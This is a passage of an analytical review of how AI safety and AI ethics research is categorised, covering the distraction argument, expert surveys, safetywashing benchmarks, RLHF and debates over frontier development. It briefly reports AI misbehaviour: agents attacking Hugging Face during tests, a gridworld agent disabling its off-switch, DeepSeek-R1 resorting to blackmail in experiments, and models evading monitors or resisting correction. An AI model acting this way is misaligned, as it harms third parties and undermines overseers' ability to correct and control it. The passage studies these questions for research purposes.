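- **Extremity:** does the researcher care about harms of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

Each question has a range of answers, and writers switch between the questions without noticing. A 2017 careers guide defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society was already grappling with, but defined long-term issues by capabilities, or how advanced the AI would have to be.

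A problem can be near on one scale and far on another, as these invented cases show:

| Case | AI required | When the harm arrives | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software marks down women's applications | Existing | Immediately | High | Many applicants |
| A city stores every resident's face, and a later government uses the archive to find its opponents | Existing | Decades later | Low | Perhaps a whole country |
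| A far more persuasive system swings an election in the week of its release | Advanced | Within days of release | Low | A whole country |
| An AI system takes permanent control | Advanced | On takeover, then indefinitely | Low | Everyone |

Researchers can easily overlook the face archive. Those who study present harms may measure how often the cameras misidentify people, while those who study advanced AI may ignore the cameras because they are so ordinary. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry about this kind of neglect, and they focus most of their own research on the lasting effects of fairly simple AI, such as inequalities that present algorithms could make irreversible.

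Near-term problems can also be hard to predict. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, harms from AI companions and flattering chatbots came as a surprise, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen.

Capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a topic. These two reasons often favor different topics, because the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative. They may rest on moral beliefs, for instance about whether people owe more to those alive today than to later generations. They may also rest on factual beliefs about how fast AI will improve or whether anyone can usefully prepare for it.

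An exchange from 2016 shows how the labels can obscure what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, Etzioni and Bostrom mostly disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem yet, which a better forecast would not have settled.

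### The distraction argument

Crawford's complaint has since become a standard argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspapers, blogs and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies frame the public debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.
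2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives had power over policy long before anyone discussed extinction, and in the tobacco and energy industries they used it to play down risks. Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, so companies do worry about present harms that damage their brands. That same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept that there are some trade-offs.

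These examples show that present harms still received attention, but the distraction argument depends on how much they would have received otherwise. Interest in both subjects could grow even if one slowed the other's growth. The California veto also supports both sides, since legislators had spent time on the bill before the governor rejected it. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

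Roytburg and Miller give a shorter version based on scarcity. Talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes is unavailable for harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people, who have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. The argument depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. A donor who cares only about extinction might turn to pandemics if AI no longer seemed dangerous, which would not help victims of biased software. The argument applies better to a ministry with fifty staff for all of AI, because every person it moves to one subject leaves another. The change of remit at Britain's AI Security Institute comes close to such a case, although crime and national security gained at least as much from it as existential risk did.

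AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence while existing models urgently need governing. Sinha, in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI in September 2026 and that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern.

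Rivalry between the camps might make attention scarcer. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that policymakers who watch experts quarrel may treat them as competing interest groups. In nanotechnology, they argue, a public dispute in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, whereas scientists who united against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. Their three historical cases are weak evidence that unity works, because they chose them to illustrate the point. But their proposal is easy to try wherever one rule would serve both camps, as with the hospital records.

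### What headlines do to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument on the public. Their three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

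The participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
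|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible and mostly left worries about immediate harm unchanged or slightly higher. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

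The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). Study 3 was larger and did not find a similar drop. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely there. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while Study 3 had American participants rate all the statements. Either difference might help explain the gap. The conclusion in the paper's text, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, fits the results better than its title does.

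The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, people can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that spends a million pounds on one cannot spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. Testing that would require something like comparing a funder's grants before and after it took up existential risk, alongside those of similar funders that never did.

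### What AI experts believe

If experts have different priorities because they expect powerful AI at different times, those who expect it sooner should worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes close to testing this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

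The answers formed two clusters. People who thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated also tended to think future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, which people could always turn off. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can "always just turn off" misbehaving AI, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8.

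However, the survey asked respondents when AGI *should* be built, not when they expected it. It is therefore good evidence that beliefs about control are associated with views on what matters, but poor evidence about forecasts. The closest it came to asking for a forecast was the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42 per cent agreed with. That statement combines a date with a priority, as the labels "near-term" and "long-term" do. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but wants to start preparing now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year.

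Meanwhile, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because AI well short of AGI could cause a catastrophe.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But worry may equally lead people to read about safety. Field also gave participants one of four randomly chosen articles, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One short article is a weak intervention, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the arguments is enough to persuade sceptics.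 The survey had a response rate of about 10 per cent and included at most ten or so safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it, so the clusters are more informative than the percentages.

### Normal technology and automated research

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a detailed version of the "tool" view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, and they reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. They find it hard to identify a middle ground between the two.

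In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's effects on the economy into four stages. Models improve, companies build products on them, a few people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange their work around the technology. He forecasts that the last stage will take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first they just replaced the steam engine with an electric generator. The large gains came once they brought power to each point of use and reorganised the factory around the assembly line.

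Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that a company will soon build an AI system that builds its own successor, but he denies that mass unemployment or superintelligence would follow automatically. A system that designed a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Other warnings from 2026 have much shorter timescales. Several companies say they are racing towards self-improving AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Sinha.

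These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are largely about different events. Slow adaptation delays job losses and new treatments, since employers and hospitals have to change first. It does not delay harms that can happen without businesses adopting AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out from inside a test. One person could therefore reasonably expect AI to transform work in the 2040s and a serious accident to happen at a laboratory next year.

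The forecasts conflict over what automated AI research would achieve. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to help most with qualities a computer can check, such as speed, and much less with judgement and creativity. Anyone who expects superintelligence to follow quickly must think the improvement would extend further. Narayanan's team is gathering evidence on this by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that researchers have solved but not yet published, and having those researchers judge the agents' work.

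The two sides also disagree less about values than about forecasts. Narayanan says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same future, but they think competition will push society towards it, while Narayanan thinks policy and politics can prevent it.

### From hypothetical to observed

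In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gave the classic argument for waiting when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He asked how anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody had set foot on the planet. A year later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided the issue by keeping to examples about cleaning robots. In 2017, "AI Safety Gridworlds" had to use a simple grid world to show an agent disabling its off-switch.

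Researchers no longer have to imagine such behaviour, because in July 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets during tests. By Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions, these problems now involve near-term capabilities and are fairly certain to occur in some form. The extremity of the harm has not changed in the same way, because people stopped the agents and nobody permanently lost control of them.

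The incidents also weaken one form of the complaint that talk of AI safety is a distraction. Sinha names the attack on Hugging Face as one of two triggers for the wave of safety talk in September 2026. That attack was itself a present harm, so attention to it cannot distract from present harms in general, though it may still draw attention away from discrimination or surveillance.

The lists have converged only in part, even though the wording of safety and ethics papers has grown more alike. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy of harms left out dangers that depended on abilities several years away, but the company's 2025 scheme and the International AI Safety Report both cover systems that act against their makers' wishes. Meanwhile, the UK institute has dropped bias and the international report has dropped the environment. In these few cases, problems once called long-term have entered lists about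 existing AI more readily than social harms have entered lists about advanced AI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that research on corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and on resistance to deliberate attacks applies to both present and future systems. Their review only covers papers up to November 2023, so this overlap existed before the incidents.

Stix and Maas asked in 2021 whether the failures of existing systems are small-scale versions of those that much more capable systems would have, or whether nobody can extrapolate that far. The incidents of 2026 have made the question more pressing but haven't answered it. Someone who sees the Hugging Face attack as an early, clumsy version of a takeover will list it under loss of control, while someone who sees it as the result of a badly sealed test will list it under cybersecurity, next to attacks by ordinary criminals. They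 could agree on the timeline so far and still expect different things from the next generation of models.

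## Which methods count as safety work

People can agree about which harms matter and when to expect them, and still disagree about what kind of work would prevent them. A mathematician who proves theorems about ideal reasoners, an engineer who tries to trick a chatbot into explaining nerve agents, and a company that trains the most capable model it can afford may all call their work AI safety research. People who list research problems need a rule for which of this work to include, but many never state it.

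### Rules of admission

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception classifies work by the researcher's aim, so philosophical arguments about what might go wrong can qualify, as can tests of current models and techniques for training better ones. It also includes work that aims to reduce harm but has no effect.

Other rules select work by its method. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts if it applies safety engineering. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments in 2016. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted problems that people could start on immediately, but their list was very different because mathematicians can start on theorems about machines that nobody knows how to build.

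Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, judges whether a method counts as safety work by its results. He and his co-authors want safety research to make AI safer relative to how capable it is.

Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot to state how confident it is in each answer. If safety work is defined by its aim, the project counts if the company wants to protect patients, but not if it only wants fewer refunds. It counts as safety engineering in either case, because a chatbot that reports low confidence can refer the case to a doctor, and the company can start experiments immediately. Whether the project makes the chatbot safer relative to its ability depends on the formula the company uses to score it.

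### Theory before the systems exist

Soares and Fallenstein turned to theory because the makers of a very capable agent might get only one attempt. If so, researchers who wait until such an agent exists to study it will be too late. Theory also doesn't become obsolete when new models appear. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), for example, consists of definitions and proofs that don't depend on any particular AI model.

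Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for experiments. There are so many possible systems, failures and remedies that someone relying on theory alone can easily focus on a problem that never arises and miss a large one that does. Experiments correct such mistakes. But the company concedes to the theorists that if safe AI is close to impossible, the evidence may still look encouraging until very powerful systems exist.

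In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to show how little argument alone can settle. They wrote plausible arguments for and against several research topics, including resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. One argument was that a person who can tolerate poison is no cleverer for it, so resistance may be separate from general ability. The opposing argument was that a superintelligent system would hardly fall for simple tricks, so greater ability may solve the problem. When the team measured resistance to older attacks, such as typos and swapped words, it mostly rose with ability, while resistance to newer attacks did not.

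Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research, which goes well beyond their measurements. They showed that arguments are a poor way to predict how test scores will correlate. Soares and Fallenstein made a different kind of prediction, that capable agents would have reasons to resist correction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that speculation can help identify failures of that sort.

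Language models gave experimenters much more to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 list and now Anthropic's chief executive, says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal.

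The survey *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) measures the change. Its author collected 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, and a language model scored 477 of them by how much their main result depended on advanced AI. Up to 2022, 88.0 per cent needed either no AI model or only one less capable than the best of the day. The share fell to 61.3 per cent in 2023 and has barely changed since. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which found that the model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of the main trials, is one of the newer experiments that nobody could have run in 2016. By contrast, none of the 43 theory papers in the survey needed one of the most capable models or gained much from one.

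### Safety relative to capability

An externality is a side effect that falls on other people, such as smoke from a factory. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied the idea to safety research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). A capabilities externality is an increase in AI's general abilities that safety research causes as a by-product. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to keep this increase small. Ren's team, which includes them both, calls the goal "differential safety progress", meaning that safety improves out of proportion to other things.

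They have two reasons for this rule. First, making a model more capable reduces some dangers but increases others. The model makes fewer blunders, but it also gives more help to someone planning an attack, so a method that improves every ability at once may leave the world no safer. Second, companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers add most by working on problems that this progress won't fix.

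Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which differs from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's use of the term. This need not be deliberate. Work by a well-known safety team tends to be called safety work automatically, and researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary projects in terms that appeal to safety funders.

To find out which safety benchmarks (standard tests) allow this, the team took four steps:

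1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They put the results on a common scale and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
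3. They ran the models on each safety benchmark and, where necessary, reversed the scoring so that higher always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. It compares only the order of the models, and runs from 100 per cent for the same order to −100 per cent for the reverse.

Here is an example with five invented models. There are only two ability tests, and their results rise together, so the principal component weights them equally. Each model's capability score is therefore the sum of its two standardised results divided by √2.

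| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.81 | 35 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.77 | 48 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.54 | 44 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.04 | 58 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.08 | 66 | 45 |

For *n* models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only models B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A company could therefore improve its truthfulness score just by building a bigger model, but the extra size would not help the model resist jailbreaks.

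The real results were similarly mixed. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the team counted correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
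| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. This split doesn't match the usual border between AI safety and AI ethics. Most of the bias tests, which many safety researchers treat as marginal, measured something separate from capability, while the tests of alignment and scalable oversight, which are central to the field, mostly tracked it.

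For the medical chatbot, the choice of formula can determine which version scores better. Suppose one version is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure, while another is right 95 per cent of the time and always says it is certain. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The honest version gets 0.24 and the overconfident version 0.05, because accuracy also improves the score. Calibration error measures only the gap between stated confidence and how often the model is right, so the honest version gets a perfect 0 and the overconfident version 0.05. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only a 20.1 per cent correlation.

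### What a correlation leaves out

Even if a benchmark correlates with capability across models, a particular technique can raise the benchmark score without raising capability. If a laboratory retrains a model so that its truthfulness score rises from 58 to 66 while its knowledge and maths scores stay the same, that is differential progress, even though truthfulness has a 90 per cent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would solve the problem in principle, but say that researchers often ignore such rules. They cite BBQ, a test of bias that includes a contrasting set of questions to check ordinary comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on those comprehension questions as a safety measure.

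Ren and colleagues are less fair to scalable oversight. Their evidence includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which scores have a 77.7 per cent correlation with capability. GPQA's makers wanted hard questions so that researchers could test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures how well the people do, which a model's own score doesn't show. Ren and colleagues reply that in practice much scalable oversight research has turned into improving scores on maths and question-answering, and where that has happened their complaint is justified.

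They also acknowledge that a low correlation with ability proves little by itself. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. At the other extreme, the weapons tests measure almost nothing but ability, with the sign reversed. They don't encourage safetywashing, because a more capable model scores worse on them.

Ren and colleagues also advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will probably solve. This is sensible if they do so soon enough and thoroughly enough. But if a better model makes dangerous mistakes a tenth as often and people use it twenty times as much, the total number of dangerous mistakes doubles.

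### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case for the rule. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this is useful because people can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. The method addresses a central problem of the training lists, which is how to convey a goal that nobody can put into a formula. It also makes models more valuable, so people in the field still argue about whether it was really safety research.

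Anthropic says reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was safety work, and gives three reasons. First, later safety techniques depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback. Second, RLHF makes models more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research. Third, if alignment work makes products more valuable, companies have a reason to invest in it.

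According to the last reason, the capabilities externality is an advantage. Both sides can agree that human feedback made models more valuable, but they disagree about whether the resulting money paid for more safety work or a faster race. It probably paid for some of both.

Ren and colleagues argue that people prefer cleverer assistants, so training a model to please them partly trains it to be clever. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models, which had not yet been trained to chat, outscored many chat models. Chat models also had a calibration error 11.5 per cent higher on average than base models, though human feedback may not be the cause, since it is only one part of chat training. These figures show that popular tests exaggerate how much alignment training achieves, but they don't show that it achieves nothing. To find out whether it achieves anything, researchers would have to measure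 something other than general quality, such as how often a model helps with a crime, before and after training the same model on human feedback.

Later work has made safety and capability harder to separate. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering. The model behaved more safely when it had more computing power for reasoning. The technique uses general ability to produce safety, so it would be odd to exclude it from safety work for that reason. The relevant comparison is still between the safety it adds and any danger it creates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, but he also wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.

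### Lists sorted by remedy

Several recent lists group research by how it would address AI's dangers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio et al., 2025) divides it into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. These categories work as layers of defence, so monitoring may catch a fault that training missed. Reward hacking falls under all three, because researchers can measure it, train against it, or watch for it in deployed systems.

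Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is closer to a laboratory's list of research tasks. It covers evaluating models' abilities and alignment, understanding how they reach their answers, controlling models that may be misaligned, scalable oversight, and resistance to attacks. A researcher at Berkeley published a broader taxonomy of technical safety the same year that includes formal proofs, privacy and the theory of rational agents. Unlike the 2018 and 2021 training lists, it puts fairness in a final group of topics, including effects on society, that are relevant but "less associated" with safety.

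All three are lists of technical research, so they leave out most questions of law and institutions. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to addressing these questions, with research on monitoring AI across society and making society more resilient. A company's plan for its own conduct can cover more. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has four headings (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), and under policy the company promises to propose ways for governments to manage AI risks across the industry.

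*A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of the 2024 meeting on openness, gives people affected by AI a much larger role. It lists participation first among its five research priorities, ahead of content filters, shared safety tools, safeguards for agents and better taxonomies of harm. The group of more than 45 people reasoned that the communities most harmed have too little influence over the remedies. This disagreement over participation is about method, because consulting the people a system harms is a way of finding faults, much like testing, if they know things about the harm that its developers don't. If they don't, consulting them may still be fair, but it is no substitute for testing.

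None of these lists has a heading for pausing development. A pause isn't a research project, so leaving it off a list of research doesn't imply rejecting it. However, research on how governments could verify a pause would easily fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. A reader who mistakes a list of research for a complete list of remedies will assume that development has to continue while the research goes on.

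### Building models in order to study them

Anthropic has long argued that serious safety research requires frontier models. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

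In its announcement, the Center also charged that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The signatories include Nate Soares, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who helped write earlier lists of dangers, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These people are very unlikely to share a definition of safety. They endorse the same conclusion for different reasons, as in the agreements Stix and Maas recommend, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which reason is right.

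In 2023, Anthropic gave its reasons for doing safety research on large models. It argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, and proving that large models are dangerous would probably require studying them directly. The company acknowledged that this research could speed up the development of the technology it feared.

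The 2026 survey tested part of this argument. Only 13 of the 477 works (2.7 per cent) needed a frontier model for their main result. In another 32.9 per cent, stronger models helped but were not essential. Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3 per cent needed a frontier model. The share was highest in research on controlling and monitoring AI, at 8.9 per cent, because a model too weak to evade its overseers is a poor test of them.

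These figures are strong evidence against the claim that safety research in general has to take place at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that progress in capability was unnecessary, since many of the ordinary models in the survey would have been remarkable a few years earlier, and researchers have them only because developers kept building more capable models. The figures also cover only published work, and researchers without access to frontier models will naturally choose projects that don't need them. Still, the figures suggest that most researchers would have plenty to study during a pause.

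Safety research can require access to frontier models without requiring the researchers to build them. The UK's AI Security Institute studies models that companies give it access to, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. If outsiders can do the research with such access, a company needs another reason to build frontier models.

Amodei (2026) also gives influence as a reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a successful company's good practices spread to its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. He admits that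 the leading company has the most influence, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether the benefit outweighs this acceleration depends on what the industry would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down and proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because its benefits are so great. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing less generously. In that reading, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will slow down only if they do. A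 company can consistently support speed limits while keeping pace with its rivals until those limits exist, but critics object that such a company is no safer than its rivals.

Part of the dispute is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the research needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. A careful company at the frontier could make good use of a year or two if that is enough, but if the work will take many years, the most valuable safety measure may be a pause, which none of the research lists contains.

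## How well the categories fit the evidence

Readers can easily see that a list of research has no heading for a pause in AI development, but they need counts to tell whether the lists as a group match what goes wrong or how researchers actually divide up. Several teams have counted risks in documents, harms in the news, topics in papers and links between authors. Each team had to choose categories before counting, and some of the results follow largely from that choice.

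### Risks in 74 frameworks

MIT's AI Risk Repository, the largest count of documents, grew from 777 risks in 43 frameworks in 2024 to 1,725 risks in 74 frameworks by March 2026. *The AI risk repository* describes the method. The team's searches returned 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices to put promising records first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and the public later suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. All but five of the 74 frameworks appeared after 2020.

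The team recorded each risk in its source's words and classified it under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy, adapted from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, covers cause, intent and timing. Each of these also has an "other" category for risks that are ambiguous or fit both main categories. The domain taxonomy began as DeepMind's six areas of harm. The coders applied those areas to a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until they had a stable set of seven domains and 24 subdomains. Most of the risks that did not fit concerned failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and races between developers or weak governance. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain has a human cause, is intentional, happens after deployment, and belongs to the malicious use domain.

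| Question | Answers, as shares of risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI 42%, a human 38%, other 20% |
| Is it on purpose? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does it happen? | Before deployment 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination is a human acting on purpose after deployment (18 per cent), followed by an AI system causing unintended harm after deployment (14 per cent). In their plainest form, the old categories of misuse and accident therefore cover only about a third of the problems people list.

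| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Human–computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7 per cent mention risks from many AI agents interacting. Sixteen per cent mention damage to a society's shared sense of what is true, and the same share mention AI that works worse for some groups than for others.

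These are shares of entries, so a framework that splits fraud into ten kinds adds ten risks to the count. The team did not try to record how likely or severe any risk is. The method also favors DeepMind's harm taxonomy. Three overlapping papers by Weidinger and colleagues are among the 74, and the team built its domains from one of them, so most entries could be expected to fit.

### What the rules leave out

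The team excluded documents about a single sector or place, a single kind of risk, or a single AI tool. It also excluded documents about sources of risk in the abstract, documents about how to assess risk, and documents not in English. It added the rule on single kinds of risk and the rule on sources and assessment after registering its plan, to keep only the most relevant documents.

Because of its inclusion rules, the repository is a good guide to general lists of risks but a poor one to AI safety writing as a whole. The rules exclude documents about a single risk, so a long taxonomy devoted to AI welfare would be left out. The figure of 3 per cent therefore shows that general lists seldom mention AI welfare, but it is little evidence of how many people study it. The rules also exclude methods of assessment such as Leveson's hazard analysis, and with them much of safety engineering. The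 74 documents include Critch and Russell's tree and the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, either of MIRI's agendas, or Critch and Krueger's report, presumably because those documents list research problems.

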